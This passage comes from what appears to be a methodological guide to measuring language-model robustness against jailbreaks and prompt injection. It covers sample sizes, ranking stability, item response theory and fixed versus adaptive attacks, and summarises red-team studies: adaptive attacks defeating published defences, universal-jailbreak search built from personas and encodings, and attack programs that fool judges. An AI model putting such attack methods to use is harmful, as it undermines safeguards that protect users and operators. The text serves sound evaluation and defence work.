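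Suppose a prompt takes an hour to write at $30 an hour, each run costs 50 cents, and the variances are again 0.06 and 0.10. The formula then gives six runs per prompt. A budget of $15,000 buys about 492 prompts with one run each, for a standard error of 1.80 points, or 455 prompts with six runs each, for a standard error of 1.56. If human judging raises the cost of each run to $5, the formula gives two runs per prompt. If the tester already has more suitable prompts than the budget can cover, each prompt should get one run.

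A similar formula gives the number of prompts to request from each writer, provided that the claim extends to other writers:

*m* = √( ((1 − *r*) / *r*) × (cost of a new writer / cost of one more prompt) )

If interviewing and training a writer take five hours, each prompt takes one hour and *r* is 0.05, a fixed budget gives the most precision at about ten prompts per writer. In 300 paid hours, 20 writers could produce ten prompts each, for an effective sample size of 138. Five specialists could produce 275 prompts in the same time, but the effective sample size would be only 74. Fifty writers would have time for one prompt each, for an effective sample size of 50. Specialists may still be worth hiring, despite the lower precision, if the set should cover attacks that nobody else could write.

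In practice, a tester can divide the budget like this:

1. Run a pilot with about 15 writers, several prompts from each and at least three runs per prompt, or use earlier models' results on the same set. Estimate *r*, *B* and *W*.
2. Hire writers until each has roughly the number of prompts the formula recommends. If the pilot is too small to give a useful estimate of *r*, assume 0.05.
3. Spend what remains on new prompts, running each as many times as the formula for *k* recommends.
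4. Set aside extra runs for prompts that gave mixed results, if the report will make claims about them individually. Leave those extra runs out of the overall ASR, or the unstable prompts will count too heavily.

It may be worth paying for a second judge before paying for related prompts or repeated runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared 360 designs for scoring responses from AILuminate, where disagreement between judges was the main source of variation. Three prompt wordings and three judges, with no repeats, lowered the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of the simplest design. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats lowered it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the simplest design.

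## Checking whether a ranking is stable and whether the set can be shortened

The sample-size formulas require guesses about how often two models will disagree and how similar the results on related prompts will be. Once a few models have answered the prompts, a tester can instead drop part of the set, rank the models again and see what changes. This also suggests whether a shorter set would have been enough.

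### Resampling a pilot

1. Build a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each model. Enter 1 if the prompt succeeded and 0 if it failed, or the average over several runs. Record the prompt's writer, base request and attack technique in the same row.
2. Choose what to resample. If the claim extends to other writers, draw whole writers at random, with all their prompts. Put each writer back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
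3. Calculate every model's ASR on the drawn prompts. For each pair of models, note whether the order matches the order in the full table, and count a tie as half a match.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and record how often each pair keeps its order.
5. Do it again with fewer writers, and also with more than the pilot has. Plot the results against the number of prompts, with one line for each pair.

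The plot would show roughly the following for three invented models with ASRs of 10%, 12% and 20%. The numbers assume that the prompts are unrelated and that any two models have different outcomes on half as many prompts as they would if their outcomes were independent.

| Prompts drawn | 10% and 12% | 12% and 20% | 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 94% | 98% |
| 100 | 74% | 99% | over 99% |
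| 200 | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 400 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |

Fifty prompts are plenty for ordering the two distant pairs, but even 400 put the close pair in the wrong order one time in ten. An average over all the pairs would hide the errors on the close pair. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a test of systems that continue stories in words, pictures and speech, resampled 900 items to compare 32 systems. It could separate 476 of the 496 pairs, but only 17 of the 31 pairs that were adjacent in the ranking.

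Resampling whole groups of comparisons instead of single comparisons widens the uncertainty but doesn't necessarily change the ranking. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which tests research ideas written by language models, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling by group made the intervals for four of the models 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

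### Why subsets agree with the set they came from

Many papers check stability by sampling subsets of the prompts without replacement. As a subset grows, its ranking has to approach the full set's ranking, even if every prompt is badly written, because the subset eventually becomes the full set.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested how well language models moderate content, using about 200 items from each of seven existing tests. With only 50 items per test, the five ranked models came out in the same order in 92% of draws. This is unsurprising, since their scores ran from 0.44 to 0.82 and no two were closer than 0.03. A second ranking, of how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy, was less stable. Its average correlation with the full ranking was 0.944 with 100 items per test, 0.946 with 150, and exactly 1 with all 200. The correlation of 1 is not evidence of stability, because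 Hu was then comparing the full set with itself.

The size of the subset therefore matters when reading such results. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) drew subsets from an 899-item knowledge test and ranked the top ten models on each.

| Share of items drawn | Average Kendall's tau with the full ranking | Leader stays first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 94% |
| 70% | 0.93 | 98% |
| 90% | 0.97 | 100% |

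If the items are unrelated, scores on a random 90% of a set differ from the full-set scores by about a third of the full set's standard error. Scores on a random half differ by one standard error, which is also how far scores on a new set of 899 items would typically be from the population value. The first row is therefore the best forecast of the results from a new set. A tau of 0.89 among ten models means that about two or three of the 45 pairs changed order. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* warns against ranking models whose scores differ by less than about two points.

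Even that forecast accounts only for sampling noise. If the writers refined their attacks against Model A, nearly every subset will make Model A look bad. Similarly, a judge that misgrades one model's responses because of their style will do so in every resample.

### Near-ties and the winner's score

Ordinary resampling also overstates how stable the order of close pairs is. Suppose two models are equally safe, but by luck their scores differ by 1.5 standard errors. Each resample draws from the same prompts that produced this gap, so the models keep their order in about 93% of resamples, although they would keep it only half of the time on new prompts.

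*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by drawing only *N*^0.9 items from a set of *N*, which is 268 out of 500. This increases the noise while the lucky gap stays the same size, so the figure in the example above drops from 93% to about 86%, which is better but still far from 50%. The proof that the method works applies as the number of items grows without limit.

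Xu and colleagues record how often each model takes each rank across resamples, and give each model an interval containing at least 80% of its ranks. They then sort the models into tiers from the top down, adding models to a tier as long as all the intervals in it share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks and 173 entries, two systems tied for first place with 79.2%. One took first place in 30.5% of resamples and the other in 29.0%, while the third-placed system did so in 26.4%. The top tier had 13 members, and grew to 29 when the intervals were widened to 99%. A tier is therefore a group of models that the test could not separate at the chosen interval level, and its members may well differ.

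The leader's score is also usually too good, because coming first among many close rivals takes some luck as well as skill. Xu and colleagues ranked models on a random half of the items in each of 14 tests and rescored them on the other half. The leader's score dropped by 2.38 points on average. Subtracting their estimate of the luck from the first score would have left an error of 0.73 points. In a jailbreak ranking, the same effect makes the ASR of the safest-looking model too low. Choosing the winner on half of the prompts and reporting its ASR on the rest gives a fairer number.

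### Split-half reliability

A tester can also summarise the stability of a whole set in one number by splitting the prompts at random into two halves, calculating every model's ASR on each half, and correlating the two lists of scores. Related prompts, such as one writer's courtroom scenes, have to go into the same half, or the halves will agree partly because they contain similar prompts. A single split can give a high correlation by chance, so it's best to average the correlation over many splits.

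This correlation describes sets of half the size, so it understates the reliability of the full set. Let *T* be the variance of the models' true ASRs and *E* the noise variance of a score on one half. The halves share the true differences but not the noise, so their correlation is

*r* = *T* / (*T* + *E*)

The full set has twice as many prompts and therefore half as much noise. Replacing *E* with *E*/2 gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

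reliability of the full set = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

A half-set correlation of 0.80 means that *T* is four times *E*. In the full set, *T* is eight times the noise, so the reliability is 8/9, or 0.89. Scores on this set should correlate at about that level with scores on another set of the same size and kind. To reach 0.95, *T* would have to be 19 times the noise, which requires 19/8, or about 2.4, times as many prompts. A set of 360 would have to grow to about 855.

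Reliability depends on the models as much as on the prompts. Suppose the noise in a score has a standard deviation of two points. If the models' true ASRs have a standard deviation of ten points, the reliability is 100/104, or 0.96. With the same prompts and a standard deviation of only two points among the models, it is 0.50. A developer can therefore make any set look reliable by adding a few very weak models to the pilot. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few models. With eight models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.96.

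### Item response theory

All of these methods treat prompts as interchangeable, although a prompt that succeeds against every model, or against none, does nothing to rank them. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates how much each prompt contributes. In the usual two-parameter version, the probability that model *m* withstands prompt *j* is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*aⱼ*(*θₘ* − *bⱼ*)))

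Here *θₘ* is the model's standing, with higher values for safer models. The prompt's difficulty, *bⱼ*, is the standing at which a model withstands the prompt half the time. Its discrimination, *aⱼ*, measures how sharply the probability rises around that point. A program estimates all of these together from the results of many models.

A prompt's information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), measures how much we learn from it about a model's standing. The standard error of *θ* is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the information from all the prompts. Suppose the role-play request to the library chatbot has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, while a vaguely worded question about the plot has *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −4.

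| Model's standing | Withstands role play | Information | Withstands vague question | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 0.42 | 82% | 0.037 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 88% | 0.026 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 92% | 0.018 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.010 | 97% | 0.007 |

One role-play prompt is as useful as 38 vague questions for testing an average model. The tester needs harder prompts when the model is very safe, because both kinds are then almost equally useless.

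The tester can use this to pick a short fixed set that is informative across the models of interest, or to test adaptively, as some computerised exams do. In an adaptive test, the tester starts by assuming the model has an average standing, sends the prompt that is most informative for that standing, updates the estimate after the response, and repeats. The tester chooses each prompt from a fixed pool and does not rewrite the attacks. Adaptive testing gives models different prompts, so the tester can't make paired comparisons on identical prompts and has to rely on the equation to put the scores on one scale.

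The fitting is fragile because testers have only a few dozen models, whereas exam boards have thousands of candidates. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, split their models into two groups and fitted the equation to each. On AdvBench, the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one group kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68%. Without such a step, a short set chosen for high discrimination would consist largely of prompts that scored high by chance.

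### The June study of six benchmarks

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (June 2026), Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues fitted the equation to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models, fitted the equation to the others, and checked how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of those ten. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows how many adaptively chosen prompts it took to reach a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation achieved with the same number of random prompts.

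| Benchmark | Models | Prompts | Variation in discrimination | Adaptive prompts for 0.90 | Random prompts, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 0.69 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 0.61 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | 0.93 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 0.46 | 20 | 0.75 |
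| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 0.97 | 78 | 0.86 |

The fourth column is the standard deviation of the prompts' discrimination divided by its mean. Spagliardi and colleagues expected the largest reductions where this value is high, because a few excellent prompts can then replace many poor ones, and they conclude that adaptive testing shrinks such benchmarks roughly a hundredfold. The three benchmarks with the highest values don't match that figure well. AIR-Bench shrank more than 900-fold and WMDP about 16-fold, while on SafetyBench adaptive testing never reached 0.90, although about 556 random prompts did. One possible reason is that only 19 models remained for estimating the discrimination of more than 11,000 SafetyBench prompts, so adaptive testing may have favoured prompts that seemed to discriminate well only by chance. Adaptive testing also failed on HarmBench, where random prompts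 did slightly better than chosen ones.

Item response theory also contributed less to the AIR-Bench result than it appears. Thirty-eight random prompts reached 0.93, so random sampling alone would have cut the benchmark 150-fold. The Anthropic set, made up of human-written attacks, is the closest of the six to a red-team set. The selection method made a bigger difference on that set, and adaptive testing still beat random choice at 260 prompts.

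A short fixed set chosen with the equation did nearly as well as adaptive testing on several benchmarks. On AIR-Bench, the fixed set reached a correlation of 0.90 while saving 99.8% of the prompts, and adaptive testing saved 99.9%. On the other benchmarks where fixed sets reached that correlation and beat random choice, they saved 80% to 92% of the prompts.

Spagliardi and colleagues also argue that *θ* can separate models whose scores are all close to perfect. On the Anthropic set, 67 of the 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, yet their *θ* values ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread comes from a change of scale. A model that withstands 95.7% of 1,000 prompts fails on 43 of them, and one that withstands 99.9% fails on one, a difference already visible in the raw counts. The equation can widen the gap between a model with one failure and a model with two, but it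 adds hardly any evidence about that gap.

### The August study of eight benchmarks

In a study published in August, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per prompt from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks contain 5,255 prompts, of which 5,067 were usable. Most of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, but OR-Bench-Hard tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful, and TruthfulQA tests whether they repeat popular falsehoods.

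The safety benchmarks measured more than one quality. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, as one would expect if some models refuse more of everything. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions accounted for 77% of the variation between models, although one of their statistical criteria supported using two. They built a fixed 25-prompt test for each dimension and tried the tests on models they had not used for the fitting.

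| Dimension | Error, chosen prompts | Error, random prompts | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The three tests use under 2% of the prompts. The selection helped a good deal with truthfulness and barely at all with contextual harm.

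About ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated scores on HarmBench, OR-Bench-Hard and SORRY-Bench (another test of harmful requests) with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks, and cost 97% to 99% less to produce. But at 25 prompts the error was only 4% to 21% lower than with random choice, and by 50 prompts random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

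Combining benchmarks whose scores move in opposite directions as a model gets stricter made the ranking harder to recover than choosing prompts badly did. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues averaged the scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, 25 adaptive prompts recovered the combined ranking with a correlation of 0.79. After they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks measured strictness, the correlation rose to 0.96. A tester who mixes harmful and harmless prompts should therefore shorten the two parts separately.

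The fitted equation can also be used to spot response patterns that don't make sense for a model's ranking, such as withstanding hard prompts but failing easy ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to be extra cautious only in their weakest harm category, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. Their check caught 90% of the first group and 97% of the second, while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. It caught only 35% of models told to be cautious throughout, because such a model looks much like one that is really safer.

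### How ten prompts and a thousand can both be right

Power calculations show that distinguishing an ASR of 10% from one of 15% takes 683 unrelated prompts, yet ten prompts can reproduce a benchmark's ranking with a correlation above 0.9. This is partly because rank correlations can stay high even when neighbouring models are in the wrong order, which is the error that matters in a close comparison. If a ranking of ten models swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on, all five of those pairs are in the wrong order, but Spearman's correlation is still 0.94. Six adaptive prompts can't even give 82 models separate scores, because six success-or-failure results have at most 64 possible patterns.

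Putting two models in the right order 80% of the time requires a true gap of 0.84 standard errors, whereas an 80% chance of a significant result requires 2.80. Since precision grows with the square root of the number of prompts, that chance of significance takes about 11 times as many prompts. If the models' true rates are 10% and 15%, 61 unrelated prompts would order them correctly 80% of the time, but most of those results wouldn't be statistically significant.

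Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, shortened four tests of knowledge and reasoning in several ways and measured how often each pair of models kept its order, depending on the gap between them. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, no method with ten questions preserved the order of models two points apart more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, several methods, including random selection, did so more than 90% of the time. Yauney and colleagues found that ordering fairly similar models often requires about 250 questions, and that at this length more sophisticated selection methods have little advantage over random selection.

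They then looked at 32 models of the same size, most of which scored between 27% and 40%. About half of the pairs were within five points of each other, and no 25-question test could order such pairs reliably. Buyers are usually choosing between models this close, since they don't need a benchmark to tell the best model from the worst.

Short tests also depend on existing data. The ten adaptive prompts work because well over a hundred other models answered the whole benchmark first, and they keep working only while new models resemble the old ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested what happens when new models are better than any in the data, as constantly happens on leaderboards. It built short tests from the results of weaker models and used them on the top 30%. A plain random sample beat all but one of the selection methods. This problem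 may be worse for jailbreaks than for exam questions, because a developer can patch the technique that made a prompt informative.

A short test therefore works well for checking a model every day during training, when the tester has plenty of results from earlier versions and is looking for large changes. But a developer can ruin a short test by leaking fewer prompts, and an attacker can ruin it by memorising fewer. The tester still needs the long set to decide between two strong models.

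### When two sets disagree

Every method so far compares a set with parts of itself, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell (November 2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared different sets with one another. They used five benchmarks that all derive their harm categories from the usage policies of big AI companies: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. They combined each benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scoring method (the judge model, its instructions and its threshold). Thirteen small open models answered each prompt once, and all five methods scored the same responses.

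The scoring methods gave very different results. ForbiddenQuestions' method counted 97% of the responses to its prompts as unsafe. StrongREJECT's method counted about 45% of the same responses as unsafe, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left ForbiddenQuestions' method out of the rankings because it barely distinguished between models. Overall, changing the scoring method moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with median standard deviations of 15.5 and 9.9 points respectively. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive, as it held for only eight of the 13 models.

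The rankings were most stable at the top and bottom. Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination, and two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals stayed among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved most, especially those that other developers had trained further for finance or medicine. One finance model's rank varied over a range of nine places out of 13, and the ranks of another finance model and a medical model each varied over a range of six.

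Agreement also varied by harm category. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud (average correlation 0.84) and adult content (0.85), but less so on privacy (0.29), political campaigning (0.37), and hate, harassment and violence (0.39). When Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scoring methods disagreed most, they found many that asked for explanations or reflections. For example, some prompts asked how data breaches expose private information, and the methods differed on whether an explanation counts as harmful or only instructions do.

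Some of the movement in the middle must be chance, because models with similar scores swap places easily and each gave only one response per prompt. The study doesn't separate this from real disagreement between benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) does separate the two, for cybersecurity tests. It compares models' original rankings with their rankings under one standardised procedure. In 35 cases a model moved by three places or more. When the questions were resampled 5,000 times, each of these moves kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples, so a longer list of the same kind of questions would not have made the rankings agree.

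A tester can check for this with the split-half figures. Suppose two jailbreak sets each have a reliability of 0.89. If they measured the same thing, the models' scores on them should correlate at about 0.89. If the actual correlation is 0.50, dividing 0.50 by 0.89 gives an estimated correlation of about 0.56 with unlimited prompts in both sets, so adding prompts could raise it only that far. To find out why it isn't higher, the tester would have to score both sets with the same judge and read the prompts on which the models' order changes.

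## Fixed sets compared with adaptive attacks

A fixed prompt set can be a poor guide to what a persistent attacker would achieve, even if it is large, well judged and stable, because its prompts don't change when a model refuses them. Suppose the library trains its chatbot until it resists every role-play, translation and false-authority prompt in the test, and reports an ASR of zero. A reader who wants the ending tries other approaches for twenty minutes, finds one that works, and uses it on every novel in the catalogue. Another library's chatbot might fail on 2% of the same prompts, yet that reader might need a week to find an attack that works reliably against it.

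A fixed set estimates how often known attacks work, while an adaptive attack estimates how much effort it takes to find one that works. The fixed-set result is an average over prompts chosen in advance, but an attacker needs only one successful prompt and can search outside the set. A low ASR on a fixed set of any size therefore puts no upper limit on the risk from a determined attacker.

### The same defences under both kinds of attack

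The clearest evidence of the gap comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, who attacked 12 published defences. Most of these had originally reported success rates near zero. Some protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. (NIST also calls this agent hijacking.)

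In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes several prompts, sends them to the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to write the next batch. One version uses a language model to rewrite the most promising prompts, and another trains the attacking model with reinforcement learning. Three of the defences have both fixed and adaptive results on AgentDojo, a public test that comes with its own fixed attacks.

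| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special symbols | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 2% | 96% |

These results show that the defences can be beaten, but not how easily. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. In tests of filters, they also gave the attacking program the filter's confidence score, which an ordinary attacker might not see. Knowledge of the defence raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95% against MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions. Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences,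 because the tests differed.

They also held a competition with more than 500 people. The contestants collectively broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69% of them. A scenario counted as broken if any contestant broke it, so a typical contestant may well have done worse than the automated search.

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), found a similar gap on HarmBench. People who attacked over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks beat less than 10% of the time. Both the attacker and the length of the conversation differed between the two conditions, so adaptation may explain only part of the gap.

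### Results since then

Developers have since strengthened their models, partly by training them against adaptive attacks. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red that succeeds more often than human red-teamers. Training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks made prompt injection succeed much less often. The human advantage that Nasr and colleagues found may therefore have disappeared, at least for some kinds of attack.

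*aiXamine* (August 2026) tested models with ready-made jailbreaks and PAIR, an adaptive method in which one language model repeatedly revises its attack on another. Higher scores mean the model resisted more attacks.

| Model | Ready-made jailbreaks | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |
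| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 5 |

Claude 4.5, Grok 4.1 and GPT-5 scored within a point of one another on the ready-made jailbreaks but up to 58 points apart under PAIR. The six models ranked in the same order under both, except that Grok 4.1 and GPT-5 swapped places. The ready-made attacks therefore ranked the models reasonably well but gave a very poor estimate of how much they differed.

The 99 for Qwen isn't an upper limit on risk either, because PAIR is only one method, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also interfere with how it generates text. A failed attack shows only that a particular attacker didn't succeed with a particular budget.

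### Why adaptive scores are hard to compare

Extra hours help an attacker just as extra tries do. If a red-teamer has a 5% chance of breaking a model in any given hour, the model has a 60% chance of being unbroken after ten hours, but only a 13% chance after 40. Two companies with equally strong models could therefore truthfully report different results, one that its red team failed and the other that its team succeeded, because the teams worked for different numbers of hours.

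Skill causes the same problem and is harder to measure, especially since red-teamers improve with practice. A tester therefore needs to report who attacked, what they knew about the defences, how long they worked on each model, and when they were allowed to stop. For example, the finding that red-teamers failed to break a model is useful only if the report says how long they tried, such as 20 hours.

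Results also depend on how success is defined. A red-teamer looking for one embarrassing response can stop much sooner than one who needs a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on most harmful requests of a given kind. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that testers had broken every frontier model they examined, but that doing so had become significantly harder. Recording only whether each model was jailbroken would hide that change.

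### FAR.AI's cost measure

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, measures resistance by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 jailbreak components, such as personas, encodings and scripted follow-up messages, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500.

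They then tested these 1,500 attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in an area, then on half of another 24. They tried the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in the area, and counted those that worked on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks.

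| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

FAR.AI describes the conditions as identical, and they nearly were. It first screened the two strongest models, Claude and GPT, at a medium reasoning setting and the other two at a high one. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference can't explain why Claude and GPT did better.

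The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost an attacker who stops at the first one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

This attacker tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker tries each remaining attack on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from 85% with 80% power. If one attack in ten passes the first check, the attacker needs an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per attack instead of 103. The formula also gives a higher estimate of the attacker's effort when the successful attacks are variations on one idea, because ten near-copies give an attacker fewer distinct methods than ten different attacks.

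By this second measure, the cheapest area to break costs $102 for Grok and $307 for Gemini, so the claim that both broke for under $300 depends on the choice of measure. The ranking is the same under either measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also claims that a $58 attack on Grok worked across every area tested, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology with either search.

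The $14,000 figure is a lower limit on the average cost of a successful attack, so a lucky attacker could spend less. By the rule of three, finding no successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, or one in 333, and $14,000 is roughly the cost of trying 333 attacks. If the rate were one in 333, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within the first 333 tries. Grok and Gemini have the same limit in biology, where the random search also found nothing. The limit mainly reflects how much FAR.AI searched, and a longer search that found nothing would raise it.

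The judge probably made every model look somewhat safer than it is. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful responses and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as successes. With those error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. Hundreds of attacks did reach 75%, so the judge presumably missed a smaller share of successes when the attacks were strong.

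The leaderboard doesn't include adaptive attacks, and even its follow-up messages are the same whatever the model replies. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack against a live model because they cost too much to run across so many attacks and requests, though they note that these methods can be especially effective against the strongest models. The leaderboard therefore measures the cost of searching through known techniques. The red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 mentioned at the start found that adaptive attacks still succeed against leading models, which doesn't contradict Fable 5's clean result on the leaderboard.

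Expert guidance raised the share of attacks that became universal jailbreaks from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Gemini therefore looks about 3.5 times as resistant as Grok to a random search, but only 1.7 times as resistant to an expert-guided one. The ratio of attack effort between two models depends on the kind of attacker.

### Gray Swan's competitions and tracker

Gray Swan collects adaptive attacks through public competitions, in which people try to break anonymous models for prize money and revise their messages as they go. The company then uses attacks from the competitions in fixed, private benchmarks, which it runs on new models as they come out.

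The tracker had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in early December 2026. Its latest scores on the chemical and biological weapons benchmarks cover 54 models and give the chance that a single attempt breaks the model.

| Model | Report date | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 5.7% | 6.2% |

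Telling the two OpenAI models apart, at 1.4% and 2.3%, would take about 3,500 unrelated prompts if their results were independent, so their order is less certain than their lead over Gemini. Attacks taken from a competition may also favour models released after it, because nobody refined the attacks against those models. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that only 15% to 50% of competition attacks also work on other models.

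The newest competition, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Its 4,508 contestants sent 5.7 million messages, each counted as an attempt, and broke models 157,308 times. Only 1,179 contestants broke a model, and they averaged about 133 breaks each. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break, at 11.4% of attempts, and GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%, or about one message in 333. The average contestant sent more than 1,200 messages over the whole competition.

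The overall rate of 2.8% doesn't show how much models have improved since earlier competitions, because the rules and contestants changed as well as the models.

- In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models carry out harmful actions, or 3.4%.
- In a contest described in Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, an attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts, or 3.2%.
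- In another, Gray Swan required an attack to work in every one of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed.

The last contest had the strictest requirement for reliability and the highest success rate, possibly because people tested their attacks before submitting them.

Changes in who takes part can also make models look safer, because the break rate falls if the best attackers leave, even if the models stay the same. Kahn (2026) interviewed Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. In the first contest, in September 2024, red-teamers broke the weakest models within minutes, and clever red-teamers could usually break even the strongest within about a day. Models have become much more robust since then, but Fredrikson also said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the best ones, because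 attacks on agents require more technical skill.

### What each method does best

The best reason to keep a fixed set is that a tester can run it again. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. With the expert attacks, the number of universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to none, while the numbers in the other four areas stayed similar or rose.

A fixed set also takes few resources to run and gives every model the same prompts. Defenders of adaptive testing can reply that those prompts are easier for a model that has been trained against them. They can also point to the two scores of zero on FAR.AI's leaderboard, since a fixed set can't distinguish between models that withstand every prompt in it.

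Advocates of adaptive testing argue that real attackers adapt, so a test that forbids adaptation measures the wrong thing. One objection is that few people who want to misuse a model have the skill or computing power of Nasr and colleagues. That is true of someone who gives up after an evening, but people share successful attacks on forums and in code repositories, so one skilled attacker can supply many unskilled ones.

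A more serious problem is that an adaptive program may learn to fool the judge. If the program is rewarded whenever the judge records a success, it will keep any prompt that produces nonsense the judge accepts. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. A tester with thousands of successes can check a sample instead.

A cheap fixed test can also suggest where specialists should start. In FAR.AI's test, random and expert attacks did best on nearly the same combinations of model and area, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations. However, both sets of attacks came from the same 67 components and might share the same gaps.

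### Developing attacks on one group of requests and scoring them on another

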